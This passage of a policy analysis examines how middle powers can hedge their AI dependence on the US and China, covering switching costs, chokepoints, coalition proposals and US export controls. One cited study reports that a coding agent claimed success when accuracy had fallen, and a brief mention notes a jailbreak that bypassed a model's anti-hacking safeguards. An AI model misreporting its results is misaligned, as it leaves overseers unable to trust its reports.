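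The more an organisation has built around a model, the harder it is to leave. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined nearly 4,000 changes that open-source developers made to their software because a supplier was retiring a model. The table gives the median size of these changes.

| Type of application | Files changed | Lines of code added |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a prompt and uses the answer | 2 | 6 |
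| Lets the model use other software tools | 5 | 63 |
| Searches a store of documents before answering | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a model with extra training for the task | 14 | 693 |

The ministry's permit service belongs in the third row. It can keep its regulations, but it has to rebuild the search index if it also changes the model that creates it. The extra training in the last row stays with the old model, but an organisation that has kept its training examples can repeat the training on a new one.

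These figures probably understate the work of switching to a supplier in another country, since only 8 percent of the developers who named a new model changed suppliers at all. Kim estimates that 82 percent of the changes came late, after the old model had shut down. A few applications already had a software layer designed to make models interchangeable, and their developers had less to change but were hardly more likely to switch on time. A ministry that could switch in principle may still be offline for weeks if nobody has tested the replacement.

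Switching cloud providers is harder than switching AI models. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) quotes an observer who says European governments and companies "rarely even manage to switch a service" from one American cloud to another. Staff skills are part of the problem, because a team that has only sent requests to an American company's servers may never have run a model itself and would have to learn how during an emergency.

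Chip-specific software is the hardest to replace. Most AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips, and Huawei's Ascend chips need a different set of tools. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of a DeepSeek model on 16 Ascend chips. Yu had to apply twelve patches to the supplier's software and turn off several features that would have made the system faster. A separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after crashes. One of the two systems slowed down with more than about four simultaneous streams of requests. Both eventually gave correct results, and Yu concludes that engineering costs more than the hardware.

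AI may reduce the cost of moving software between chips. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move ten research projects from Nvidia chips to Google's. Eight succeeded, each using $2 to $23 of AI, with an average of 2.4 human interventions. But 53 of the 70 attempts to run the programs failed, and 26 of those failures produced no error message. In one case the agent reported success although accuracy had fallen from 86.5 to 84.9 percent. A country that plans to use an American agent to move away from American chips should also do so before any US cut-off.

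### Different models on the same chips

The main objection to layered hedging is that it diversifies models but still relies on one supplier for chips. A Chinese model on the Batam campus would still run on Nvidia hardware. Chatham House itself says that most countries' cloud computing still depends almost entirely on American providers. If Washington stopped the supply of chips and cloud services, having four models to choose from would not give a country any more computing power.

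Hedgers can reply that open weights keep a country's own chips useful after a cut-off. In the earlier example, a country needs 70 units of computing power and would keep 40. If it owns the chips behind those 40 units but has no model of its own, downloaded weights let it keep using all 40, which would otherwise be useless.

A downloaded American model such as Gemma would do this too. The Chinese supplier matters later, when the country wants a better model and the US government may have restricted the American ones.

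Open models can also reduce the amount of computing a country needs. Suppose 40 of the 70 units go to routine work. If a smaller model can do that work well enough with half the computing power, the country needs only 50 units, much closer to the 40 it owns. This does not help a government that rents all its computing from American clouds. Even the country that owns its chips is 10 units short, and it must either find computing power elsewhere or give its first supplier a reason not to leave.

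## The view that bargaining power matters more than the choice of supplier

A supplier has less reason to cut off a customer that controls something the supplier needs. Some analysts think this bargaining power protects a country better than loyalty to Washington or a second contract with Beijing, because both powers have harmed third countries. The June directive on Anthropic's models shut out America's allies along with everyone else. Reiners (2026) points out in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that China's 2025 export controls on rare earths, a response to American trade measures, also hit European companies.

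Bargaining power could also make hedging easier. In the earlier example, Chinese ties raised the chance of a cut-off from 5 to 20 percent, so a Chinese supplier had to offset more than 75 percent of the damage. If the hedging country could make a threat that lowered the 20 percent chance to 8 percent, that threshold would fall to 37.5 percent. If the threat instead halved the chance both with and without Chinese ties, the threshold would stay at 75 percent, but the country would be safer whether it hedged or aligned.

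A country can gain bargaining power by building capacity with other countries, so that a cut-off does less harm, or by controlling a chokepoint, so that a cut-off also harms the supplier.

### Modular sovereignty

A September 2026 Brookings proposal for "modular sovereignty" would have a group of middle powers develop their own capacity in some layers of AI and accept dependence in the rest. Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool the work that needs scale: large training runs, some research on general-purpose models, computing centres, testing, energy investment and shared datasets. Each country would keep control of its own applications. They would all keep buying American chips and use Chinese open models where those were cheap and safe.

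Brookings proposes that a coalition concentrate on AI for factories, robots and infrastructure, where American companies are less established than in office software. China is the stronger competitor there. It installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and has about 2 million in use, 4.5 times as many as Japan. The coalition could not beat Chinese suppliers on price, so Brookings would have it target hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and other places where buyers care who runs the system and under which country's laws. Manufacturers in member countries also have data from their own machines that outsiders can't easily collect. With federated training, they could improve a shared model without the raw data leaving their plants.

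This would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings admits that the most plausible European and national funds can provide only tens of billions. It hopes to make up much of the difference through public purchasing. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, 1 percent of which would be €20 billion. Governments would commit a share of their spending in fields such as telecoms and defence, and open their tenders to one another's companies. A firm with a binding order can borrow against it, which is how launch orders helped Airbus. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association but little capital, and no single party had to deliver a product. It never produced a rival to the American clouds.

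However, only a small part of the €2 trillion goes to AI, and the rest already pays for other things. In *Technological Chokepoints*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026) also warn against overestimating buyers' power. Britain accounts for about 3 percent of world demand for cloud services, and fewer than 1 percent of its cloud customers switch provider each year. A bloc would have more influence than Britain alone, but its members would still have to buy a product that may be worse or more expensive at first.

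Brookings suggests starting with Noetra, a Japanese company developing models for robotics and industry. Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are at its core, and 44 firms have invested. According to IDC (2026), the government programme behind it commits one trillion yen. NVIDIA (2026) says Noetra's data centre will have 27,500 of its Rubin GPUs and 140 megawatts of capacity. Verdict reports the centre should start operating in June 2028.

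Brookings acknowledges that these chips leave Noetra exposed to US jurisdiction. It concludes that Japan's strengths in data and robotics give the country leverage, but not control over its computing power. It recommends joint stockpiles of chips, smaller specialised models and, where realistic, chips from Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung. In the earlier test, stockpiles increase K, the supply that survives a cut-off, and smaller models reduce N, the amount a country needs. Brookings does not expect these measures to close the gap in frontier compute.

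Washington might also object to the project. Brookings expects it to consider licence conditions on chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts and pressure through security relationships. The draft State Department letter warns partners against "duplicative initiatives", a phrase that could cover even a coalition that does not involve China.

### A frontier model built by allied democracies

Modular sovereignty would not give its members a frontier model of their own. Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that building one together would cost allied democracies roughly $500 billion over four years.

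| Item | Leicht's estimate ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign coding agents | 3 |

Leicht says his hardware figures could be far off but are probably the right order of magnitude. He assumes about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts. Noetra's planned cluster would have less than 1 percent as many chips, although they are newer. Staff would be expensive because the project would have to recruit from American laboratories and compensate researchers for the shares they gave up by leaving.

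The most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would reliably join, partly because they need American security guarantees. Governments would pay most of the initial cost and own the resulting company. Other countries could contribute money in return for guaranteed access, but would not get full voting rights.

In February, Leicht had advised middle powers to import frontier AI and called building their own a mistake. He said that the most ambitious projects were aiming for the capacity America had the year before, and that governments backing weaker national developers would be tempted to force inferior products on their own firms. He wanted long-term import contracts with several suppliers.

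The June directive made him take the alternative more seriously because it persuaded him that allies could lose access as a side effect of American domestic policy, without anyone in Washington seriously considering them. He now thinks sceptics, himself included, dismissed joint development too readily. But he still prefers access deals and a larger role for allies in the American supply chain, and he expects the joint project will never happen. So his recommendation has changed less than his view of what countries would need if it failed. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he told Tom Reed (2026) that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost.

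Leicht also rejects a cheaper version that would stay a few months behind the frontier. He argues that a slightly weaker model won't help if the best ones prove essential and Washington withholds them, and that countries might as well import if access stays open. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj praises the essay but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing. Leicht's choice is too stark, because access can also be lost temporarily, as it was in the June suspension. A slightly weaker model could have kept most services running until the suspension ended. Leicht grants that such models offer secure access where the frontier doesn't matter and slightly weaken American developers' bargaining position.

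The EU's own plans are much smaller. On 30 July it invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, large computing centres for European companies, researchers and public bodies. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), four would have at least 75,000 accelerators each and three at least 100,000. The total would be at least 600,000, a fifth of the number Leicht wants. DW (2026) puts the planned investment at just over €30 billion ($34 billion), including €10 billion of public money. According to Open Future, the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states should match.

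Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The entire multi-year gigafactory plan comes to about 5 percent of that amount. Leicht's project would average $125 billion a year, or about 18 percent. He considers the comparison somewhat misleading, because American companies need chips to serve billions of users and a development project would not. The EU is not moving quickly, either. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) shows that the organisers extended the deadline in November, and bids are now due by 4 February 2027.

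More money would not end the dependence on American chips. According to european.cloud (2026), the European Commission has signed letters of intent for the gigafactories with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Leicht's project would also need Nvidia's chips. He proposes a "coercion shield", under which members would withhold chip-making machines, materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory if Washington blocked the sale. He hopes Nvidia would then lobby the US government to allow it. The project could work only if control of these supplies gave its members real power over Washington.

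### What each chokepoint could do

In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that a chokepoint gives a middle power leverage only if the great power can't easily replace the product, a cutoff would harm the great power more than the holder, and the holder can withstand the great power's response, at least for a while. Dylan tests these conditions on ASML, the most famous case.

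ASML clearly meets the first condition, since Sim and colleagues think a replacement for its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines would take years to develop. But a ban on new machines would do damage slowly, because chip factories would keep the ones they already have. To hurt Nvidia, the Netherlands would also have to cut off a Taiwanese manufacturer. Withdrawing maintenance would do damage sooner, since ASML's engineers work alongside its machines.

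The United States could retaliate even faster. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for EUV machines, and Washington could block its export. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for its defence. Sim and colleagues warn that losing one of its few main markets would probably cause ASML to collapse. The company spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

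Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about negotiations between 2022 and 2024, when Washington wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China some of its older deep ultraviolet machines. The Dutch imposed controls in June 2023 and extended them in 2024. Dylan found that the two governments had agreed this timetable in advance, so the rise in China's share of ASML's sales, from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, is weaker evidence that the Dutch had won time. The Dutch also revoked export licences after the Americans complained.

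None of the former US officials named Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying tougher measures. Their main reason was that the Biden administration valued its alliances. Former officials may not like to admit they were worried. The Dutch were also protecting a company's sales rather than their own access to AI, so they might take more risks in a real cut-off. Even so, Washington went ahead without giving the threat much thought. The Institute for European Policymaking's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* describes a harsher negotiation, in which the United States made its support for Ukraine part of the bargaining.

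ASML is under new American pressure from a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, which would make allies tighten their controls on chip-making equipment for China or face American restrictions. The bill would in effect stop ASML from selling new machines to China, which provides about a fifth of its revenue, and from servicing those already there. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. In late November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to block the bill. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper article that cites Reuters, adds that the Dutch would consider countermeasures with the EU if the bill passed. Reiners warns that China might punish the Netherlands if ASML complied.

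A South Korean ban on exports of high-bandwidth memory would do damage much faster than a Dutch ban on lithography machines, because output of AI processors would fall as soon as manufacturers used up their stocks. The American company Micron also makes this memory, but it could not quickly replace most of the world's supply. However, South Korean firms would lose major customers, and the country depends on American military protection. If South Korea stayed out of Leicht's coalition, as he thinks likely, the coercion shield would lack its fastest-acting measure.

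Teer (2025), in *Tech War 2.0*, concludes that China forced the United States to retreat from supposedly non-negotiable security controls by sharply reducing critical mineral exports during 2025. These minerals bring in little money but many industries need them, so China could do great damage while losing little revenue. Its economy was also big enough to withstand American retaliation, unlike that of a smaller exporter such as Kazakhstan.

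A supplier of materials may be able to use export restrictions as leverage only once. Siyi Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, gives the example of Japan, which restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019. South Korea responded by developing its own producers.

A country that hosts American data centres could cut off their electricity immediately. But the owners could move some of the work abroad, local customers might lose service, and future investors would stay away. Host countries have more influence before construction starts, when a company still needs a site. In Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelling, a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices. A country that can connect a new site quickly therefore has more to offer than one that has only cheap power. Oil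 and gas producers can do wider damage. *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* (Wood, 2026) illustrates this with the recent turmoil in the Strait of Hormuz. But high energy prices hurt every importer, including countries whose support the producer might need.

### Threats that hurt the country making them

Suppose Washington would gain 3 from cutting a country off but lose 10 if the country retaliated. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 30 percent. Now suppose the country would lose 5 from the cut-off and another 20 if it retaliated. Washington then has good reason to expect the country to accept the cut-off, so the threat of retaliation does little to protect the country, however much retaliation could harm Washington.

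A coalition can improve these numbers by compensating the member that is harmed. The EU could cover some of ASML's losses, for example, but could not easily replace American military protection. Sim and colleagues therefore advise countries to keep chokepoints as a deterrent within a coalition instead of using them routinely. Brookings is more cautious and thinks middle powers should not treat them as a means of pressure at all. It hopes mutual dependence will encourage restraint without threats.

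The Dutch commentator Arend Jan Boekestijn (2026), in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, wants Europe to stop supplying ASML machines to the United States unless Europe gets access to advanced American models. If that fails, he would have Europe talk to China. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* likewise recommends that middle powers stop sending AI chips to the United States and turn to China if Washington denies them frontier AI. A credible Chinese offer would strengthen both threats. But China would most want Europe's best chip-making machines in exchange, and selling them would provoke Washington more than almost anything else Europe could do.

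Countries can also bargain by offering something their partners want. Internationale Politik Quarterly's *Europe’s Strategic Indispensability and How to Leverage It* observes that India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are in demand as partners because of their unique assets. An offer of a large market, or of a site where a data centre can be built quickly, benefits both sides, so it is more credible than a threat that would ruin the country's own industry if carried out.

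### Adoption and small coalitions

Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, advise middle powers to compete at using AI rather than building it. They think countries with working governments and established industries can still lead in adapting frontier AI to their needs. By this reasoning, a government with €10 billion might do better to spend it on reforming hospitals and training officials than on chips for a national model.

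A country that adopts AI widely would get more from it, but would also lose more if its access were cut off. Leicht and Ball recognise this problem, and the summary published by the Foundation for American Innovation raises the questions of what arrangements could durably guarantee access to imported AI and where a country could hold a valuable bottleneck. Adoption can help create a bottleneck if it gives local firms something foreigners need, such as a factory that can make the drugs an American model designs. But while computing power is scarce, suppliers can still replace a country that has only become a better customer.

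Liu, who works on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge's Bennett School, calls complete self-reliance an illusion and argues that trying to build every layer at home wastes money and can turn ordinary trade into a weapon. Liu recommends small coalitions of countries whose specialities fit together. For example, among the companies that supply optical components for advanced AI chips, a French one specialises in the base material, an Israeli one in wafers, and an American and a Swedish one in lasers. No country controls the whole chain, so each has a reason to keep supplying the others.

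Liu's example also depends on an American company, and such a coalition would not survive a break with Washington intact. It also has little to offer countries that supply nothing the others need. Cambodia could sell minerals or host a data centre, but so could many other countries. Such a country's protection against an American cut-off depends mainly on whether China has spare computing power.

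## Whether Washington can make access exclusive

Hedging carries an extra risk only if Washington punishes countries for dealing with China. American officials want other countries to keep Chinese companies away from American chips and, increasingly, to stay out of Chinese AI projects. A data centre in Malaysia could refuse to rent Nvidia chips to Alibaba but still run one of Alibaba's open-weight models for a Malaysian bank. Malaysia would then be hedging while following the American rules on who may use the chips.

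Hedging becomes impossible only when a country must give up Chinese technology to get American chips or models. Washington has strong legal tools to control who uses American technology, but much weaker ones to control what else those users buy.

### How US export law reaches other countries

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department require a licence for exports of sensitive technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and decides on applications. Whether a chip needs a licence depends on its performance, its destination, the company receiving it and how that company will use it.

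Many Nvidia chips never enter the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a server maker may ship them straight to a customer in Brazil. The foreign direct product rule applies US export law to goods made abroad if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment. All advanced chip factories do, so the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip. In December 2024 BIS extended its jurisdiction to more foreign-made items, as the law firm Covington (2024) describes.

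BIS can also restrict chip sales based on who owns the buyer. Since November 2023 it has required a licence for advanced chips going to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is. It reminded exporters of this rule in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The same rule applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under US arms embargoes.

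Commerce can sometimes require a company to get a licence for a particular activity by sending it a private "is-informed" letter instead of publishing a rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers.

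None of this forbids a third country from buying from China. But an official who can refuse a licence can also delay it or attach conditions, without saying publicly that the buyer's Huawei contract was the reason. Washington's informal power over countries that hedge therefore depends on how many countries need licences, and that number has changed several times since the start of 2025.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and what replaced it

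In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have put nearly every country under one licensing system with three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan and Britain, would have faced few restrictions, as Tom's Hardware explains. The rule would have barred China and other adversaries from buying advanced AI chips and set a quota for each country in between, a group that included most of the world.

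The law firm Perkins Coie put the quota at roughly 50,000 GPUs, which a country could double through an agreement with Washington. In effect, the rule offered 50,000 extra GPUs in return for alignment. Orders of up to 1,700 Nvidia H100s did not count towards the quota, and specially approved companies could buy up to 320,000. Without such an approval, the Batam campus's 170,000 accelerators would have been more than three times Indonesia's basic quota.

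Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, calls this a "global rationing regime". Critics thought the rationing would backfire. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that countries such as Malaysia, India and the United Arab Emirates had based their plans on American chips, and that it might drive them to build on Chinese and open-source technology instead.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and American allies protested. The same day, BIS came closer than it ever has to legally requiring exclusivity. It warned that Huawei had probably designed or made its Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips in breach of US export rules, so anyone who used them without a licence might be breaking those rules too. The first version of the announcement referred to use "anywhere in the world". BIS soon removed that phrase but kept the warning.

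If Washington enforced this guidance worldwide, no country could lawfully use Huawei as its second source of AI chips and keep its good standing with the Commerce Department. Chinese open-weight models would still be legal. Beijing responded that anyone who helped enforce the guidance might violate China's law against foreign sanctions. A Thai company with Ascend chips could in theory face an American penalty for using them and a Chinese one for switching them off on American orders.

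The administration also tried to win customers through the American AI Exports Program, created by an executive order in July 2025. Under the program, groups of US companies put together complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, with help from government lenders. These packages make layered hedging harder even though they don't forbid anything, because a ministry that buys every layer from one consortium has less reason to keep its software interchangeable.

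During 2026 the administration considered new worldwide conditions on AI chip exports. According to 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, countries that wanted more than 200,000 chips might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. The Commerce Department denied that it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

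### The June 2026 suspension

Nobody outside the government and Anthropic has read Washington's broadest restriction on AI so far. In early June, Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most capable model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. They lost access less than two weeks later, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

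On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Fable 5 was a more limited version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had released to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no way to comply except to disable both models for everyone, including Americans. According to LBC (2026), Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available.

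The government was apparently concerned about a jailbreak that bypassed Fable's safeguards against use for hacking. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the order gave no details. As the company understood it, somebody had got the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

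*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. Just Security thinks it was most likely an "is-informed" letter under the 2018 Act. Commerce had used such letters against particular buyers, but never against all foreigners. The administration also pushed OpenAI into limiting access to its newest model, GPT-5.6.

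The restrictions ended almost as abruptly. Anthropic announced on 27 June that the government had allowed a partial return of Mythos 5, according to MeriTalk. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that the company no longer needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable was back online worldwide on 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The administration later lifted the limits on OpenAI too.

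Allies got no better treatment than anyone else. A British company that had never used a Chinese model lost Fable at the same time as a company in Jakarta that used several. The risk of such a blanket order makes hedging compare better with alignment. If the earlier example included a further 10 percent chance of an order that cuts everyone off, the chance of a cut-off would rise from 5 to 15 percent for an aligned country and from 20 to 30 percent for a hedging one. A Chinese supplier would then have to offset only half of the damage, instead of 75 percent, for hedging to match alignment.

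The episode is a weaker argument for buying Chinese chips. It lasted 18 days and involved two models. Cloud services and older models kept working, so customers needed a substitute model rather than new hardware.

The suspension also hurt the United States, because American customers lost the models too. That may not happen next time. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider controls based on users' nationality. Once a developer can reliably separate Americans from foreigners, an order against foreigners will do less damage at home, and the government will have less reason to hesitate before issuing one.

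### The rule in force since 19 November

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which replaced the Diffusion Rule, took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), which released the rule, says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The rule formally abolishes the old tiers and adds two controls.

One is a licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips sold there might end up in China. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

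The other control applies to data centres, in any country, that rent computing power to Chinese companies. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre giving such companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it is handling. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A Malaysian operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Alibaba without triggering this control, but not 800.

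Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how BIS has tried to prevent evasion. An operator can't split a Chinese customer's work among several linked sites to stay under the threshold. It needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after the chips have arrived, even if it did not import them itself. The rule still applies if the chips are inside a foreign-made server. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

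Together with older rules, the new controls produce the following pattern.

| Who would receive advanced AI chips | Does the exporter need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A company with a Chinese parent, in any country | Yes |
| A data centre in any country that serves Chinese companies above the threshold | Yes |
| A local company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes |
| An American company's data centre in those five countries | No, if the exporter reports the sale and Chinese customers stay below the threshold |
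| A local company in the Gulf states or Kazakhstan | Yes, under an older requirement that the rule restored |
| A local company in India with no large Chinese customers | No |

A Malaysian cloud company must therefore wait for a licence for chips that Amazon can bring into Malaysia without one. This could leave Malaysia with more computing power on its territory but less that would survive a cut-off by Washington (K in the earlier notation), because American companies would own and run a larger share of it. The Batam campus's operator is not American, so further chips for the campus may need licences unless an American company receives or uses them.

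BIS did not base its choice of the five countries on diplomatic loyalty. Singapore is on the list even though it is a founding member of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration in the same month. The rule shuts out Chinese companies as customers, which will cost host countries some rent. It does not mention Chinese models or Huawei chips, and it leaves the hosts free to buy from China.

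It also creates ways to punish governments. BIS plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the possible penalties it lists include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. These penalties are for helping China get American chips. But an administration could use the same licences and penalties to discourage purchases of Chinese technology, without writing another rule.

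### The draft letter and the trade agreements

The State Department has been more direct about making countries choose sides. On 14 August Reuters reported on a draft letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement in June. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the letter's central line: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Under the draft, the United States would exclude countries that signed up to China's rival framework from Pax Silica and the investment opportunities reserved for its members. The obvious target was Kazakhstan, then the only country in both camps.

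A draft is not binding, and the department could have softened this one or never issued it. But it has since taken much the same position in public, in its statement about trusted partners and competing initiatives.

The demand covers only "initiatives", of which WAICO is the clear example, so a country can stay out of WAICO while its schools run Qwen and its factories buy Chinese robots. A country that loses its place in Pax Silica loses investment and a seat at meetings. This is less serious than losing chip licences, which could stop a data centre from opening. The two penalties would become equally serious only if the Commerce Department began using the State Department's list of trusted partners to decide who gets licences. It could easily do so with Kazakhstan, which already needs licences for Nvidia's chips.

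Some trade agreements go further on paper. Malaysia signed one with the United States in October 2025, in return for limits on the tariffs President Trump imposed. It agreed to cooperate with American export controls and to take measures similar to those the United States adopts against third countries for economic or national security reasons. The United States may end the agreement and bring back the tariffs if Malaysia makes a new trade deal with a country that threatens essential American interests. The text doesn't name China, but most observers took the clause to mean China. Cambodia signed a similar agreement on the same day.

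Washington could use these clauses to demand exclusivity by defining a Huawei data centre as a security matter and asking Malaysia to restrict it. But their legal force is doubtful. The Malaysian agreement was to take effect only after both governments confirmed that they had completed their domestic procedures. Then in February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's tariffs did not authorise them, so Malaysia lost much of its reason for making the concessions.

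Malaysia's government can't ignore the clauses, even if they never become binding. Washington can impose tariffs under other laws, and since November it has also been able to hold up licences for chips going to Malaysian companies. A country that expects to need those licences may follow the clauses quite closely even if they are unratified.

### Why the demands are hard to enforce

Washington can punish a country for using Chinese technology only if it finds out about it. A large Huawei cluster is hard to hide, because somebody has to buy the chips, connect the power and find customers. But anyone can download an open-weight model, and outsiders would see little evidence that a ministry was running one on its own servers. A ban on Chinese models would therefore depend mostly on voluntary compliance.

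Washington has trouble even keeping track of American chips. Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* describes a smuggling network, broken up in December 2025, that had moved more than $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs to China through places including Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore. At $30,000 a chip, that is over 5,000 GPUs. American officials are also looking into a company called Megaspeed. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Megaspeed made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia. Some of the chips from those deals may have gone to China.

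The government created some of the gaps itself. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, although Trump officials dispute that the gap existed. The confusion came from the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS took a year to clarify that the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned companies still applied (Mondaq, 2026).

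The November rule makes exporters and data centre operators do much of the checking, including finding out who ultimately owns their customers. But *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that Commerce is engaging less with industry while putting more emphasis on enforcement. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) points out that BIS has published neither evidence on each of the five countries nor a way to tell whether the new licences are working. The Thai government, for example, has no published target to meet if it wants to get off the list.

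### What exclusivity would cost the United States

Refusing a licence also costs Nvidia a sale, but the loss is small while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell them to somebody else. American cloud companies would suffer more from a quarrel with a country where they have already built data centres, which may be why BIS exempted them in the five countries. The exemption lets Washington put pressure on Malaysian companies without stopping Microsoft's construction in Malaysia. But local users can still rent computing power from Microsoft, so the pressure is incomplete.

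Frequent policy changes have done more damage to Washington's credibility. A government that cancelled its Chinese contracts in January 2025 to qualify for the doubled quota would have found four months later that the quota no longer existed. In September 2025 BIS extended its trade restrictions to companies owned by firms already on its blacklists, then suspended that rule for a year six weeks later, during a truce with Beijing (Federal Register, 2025). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then opened the way to selling chips of the Nvidia H200's class to China itself, sales that BIS had previously presumed it would refuse. Washington is considering licences to supply the Chinese AI industry, which makes it awkward to ask Indonesia to avoid that industry.

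A hedging country can take some comfort from this, since it may only have to wait for the next reversal, but a reversal can also tighten the controls. The same administration that promised in 2025 to free AI exports from bureaucracy stopped two models overnight in 2026. Congress may also make it harder to loosen the controls again. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule as "an important step".

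### Legal objections

Several parts of the November rule are open to legal dispute. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centre operators signed Chinese customers on that basis. The new rule mostly avoids conflicting with that advice by controlling the chips rather than the rental. Operators already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of the earlier arrangements "contestable".

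The rule would be difficult to challenge in American courts because the 2018 Act exempts export controls from most judicial review. BIS issued the rule without first consulting the public, but it is taking comments until 19 January.

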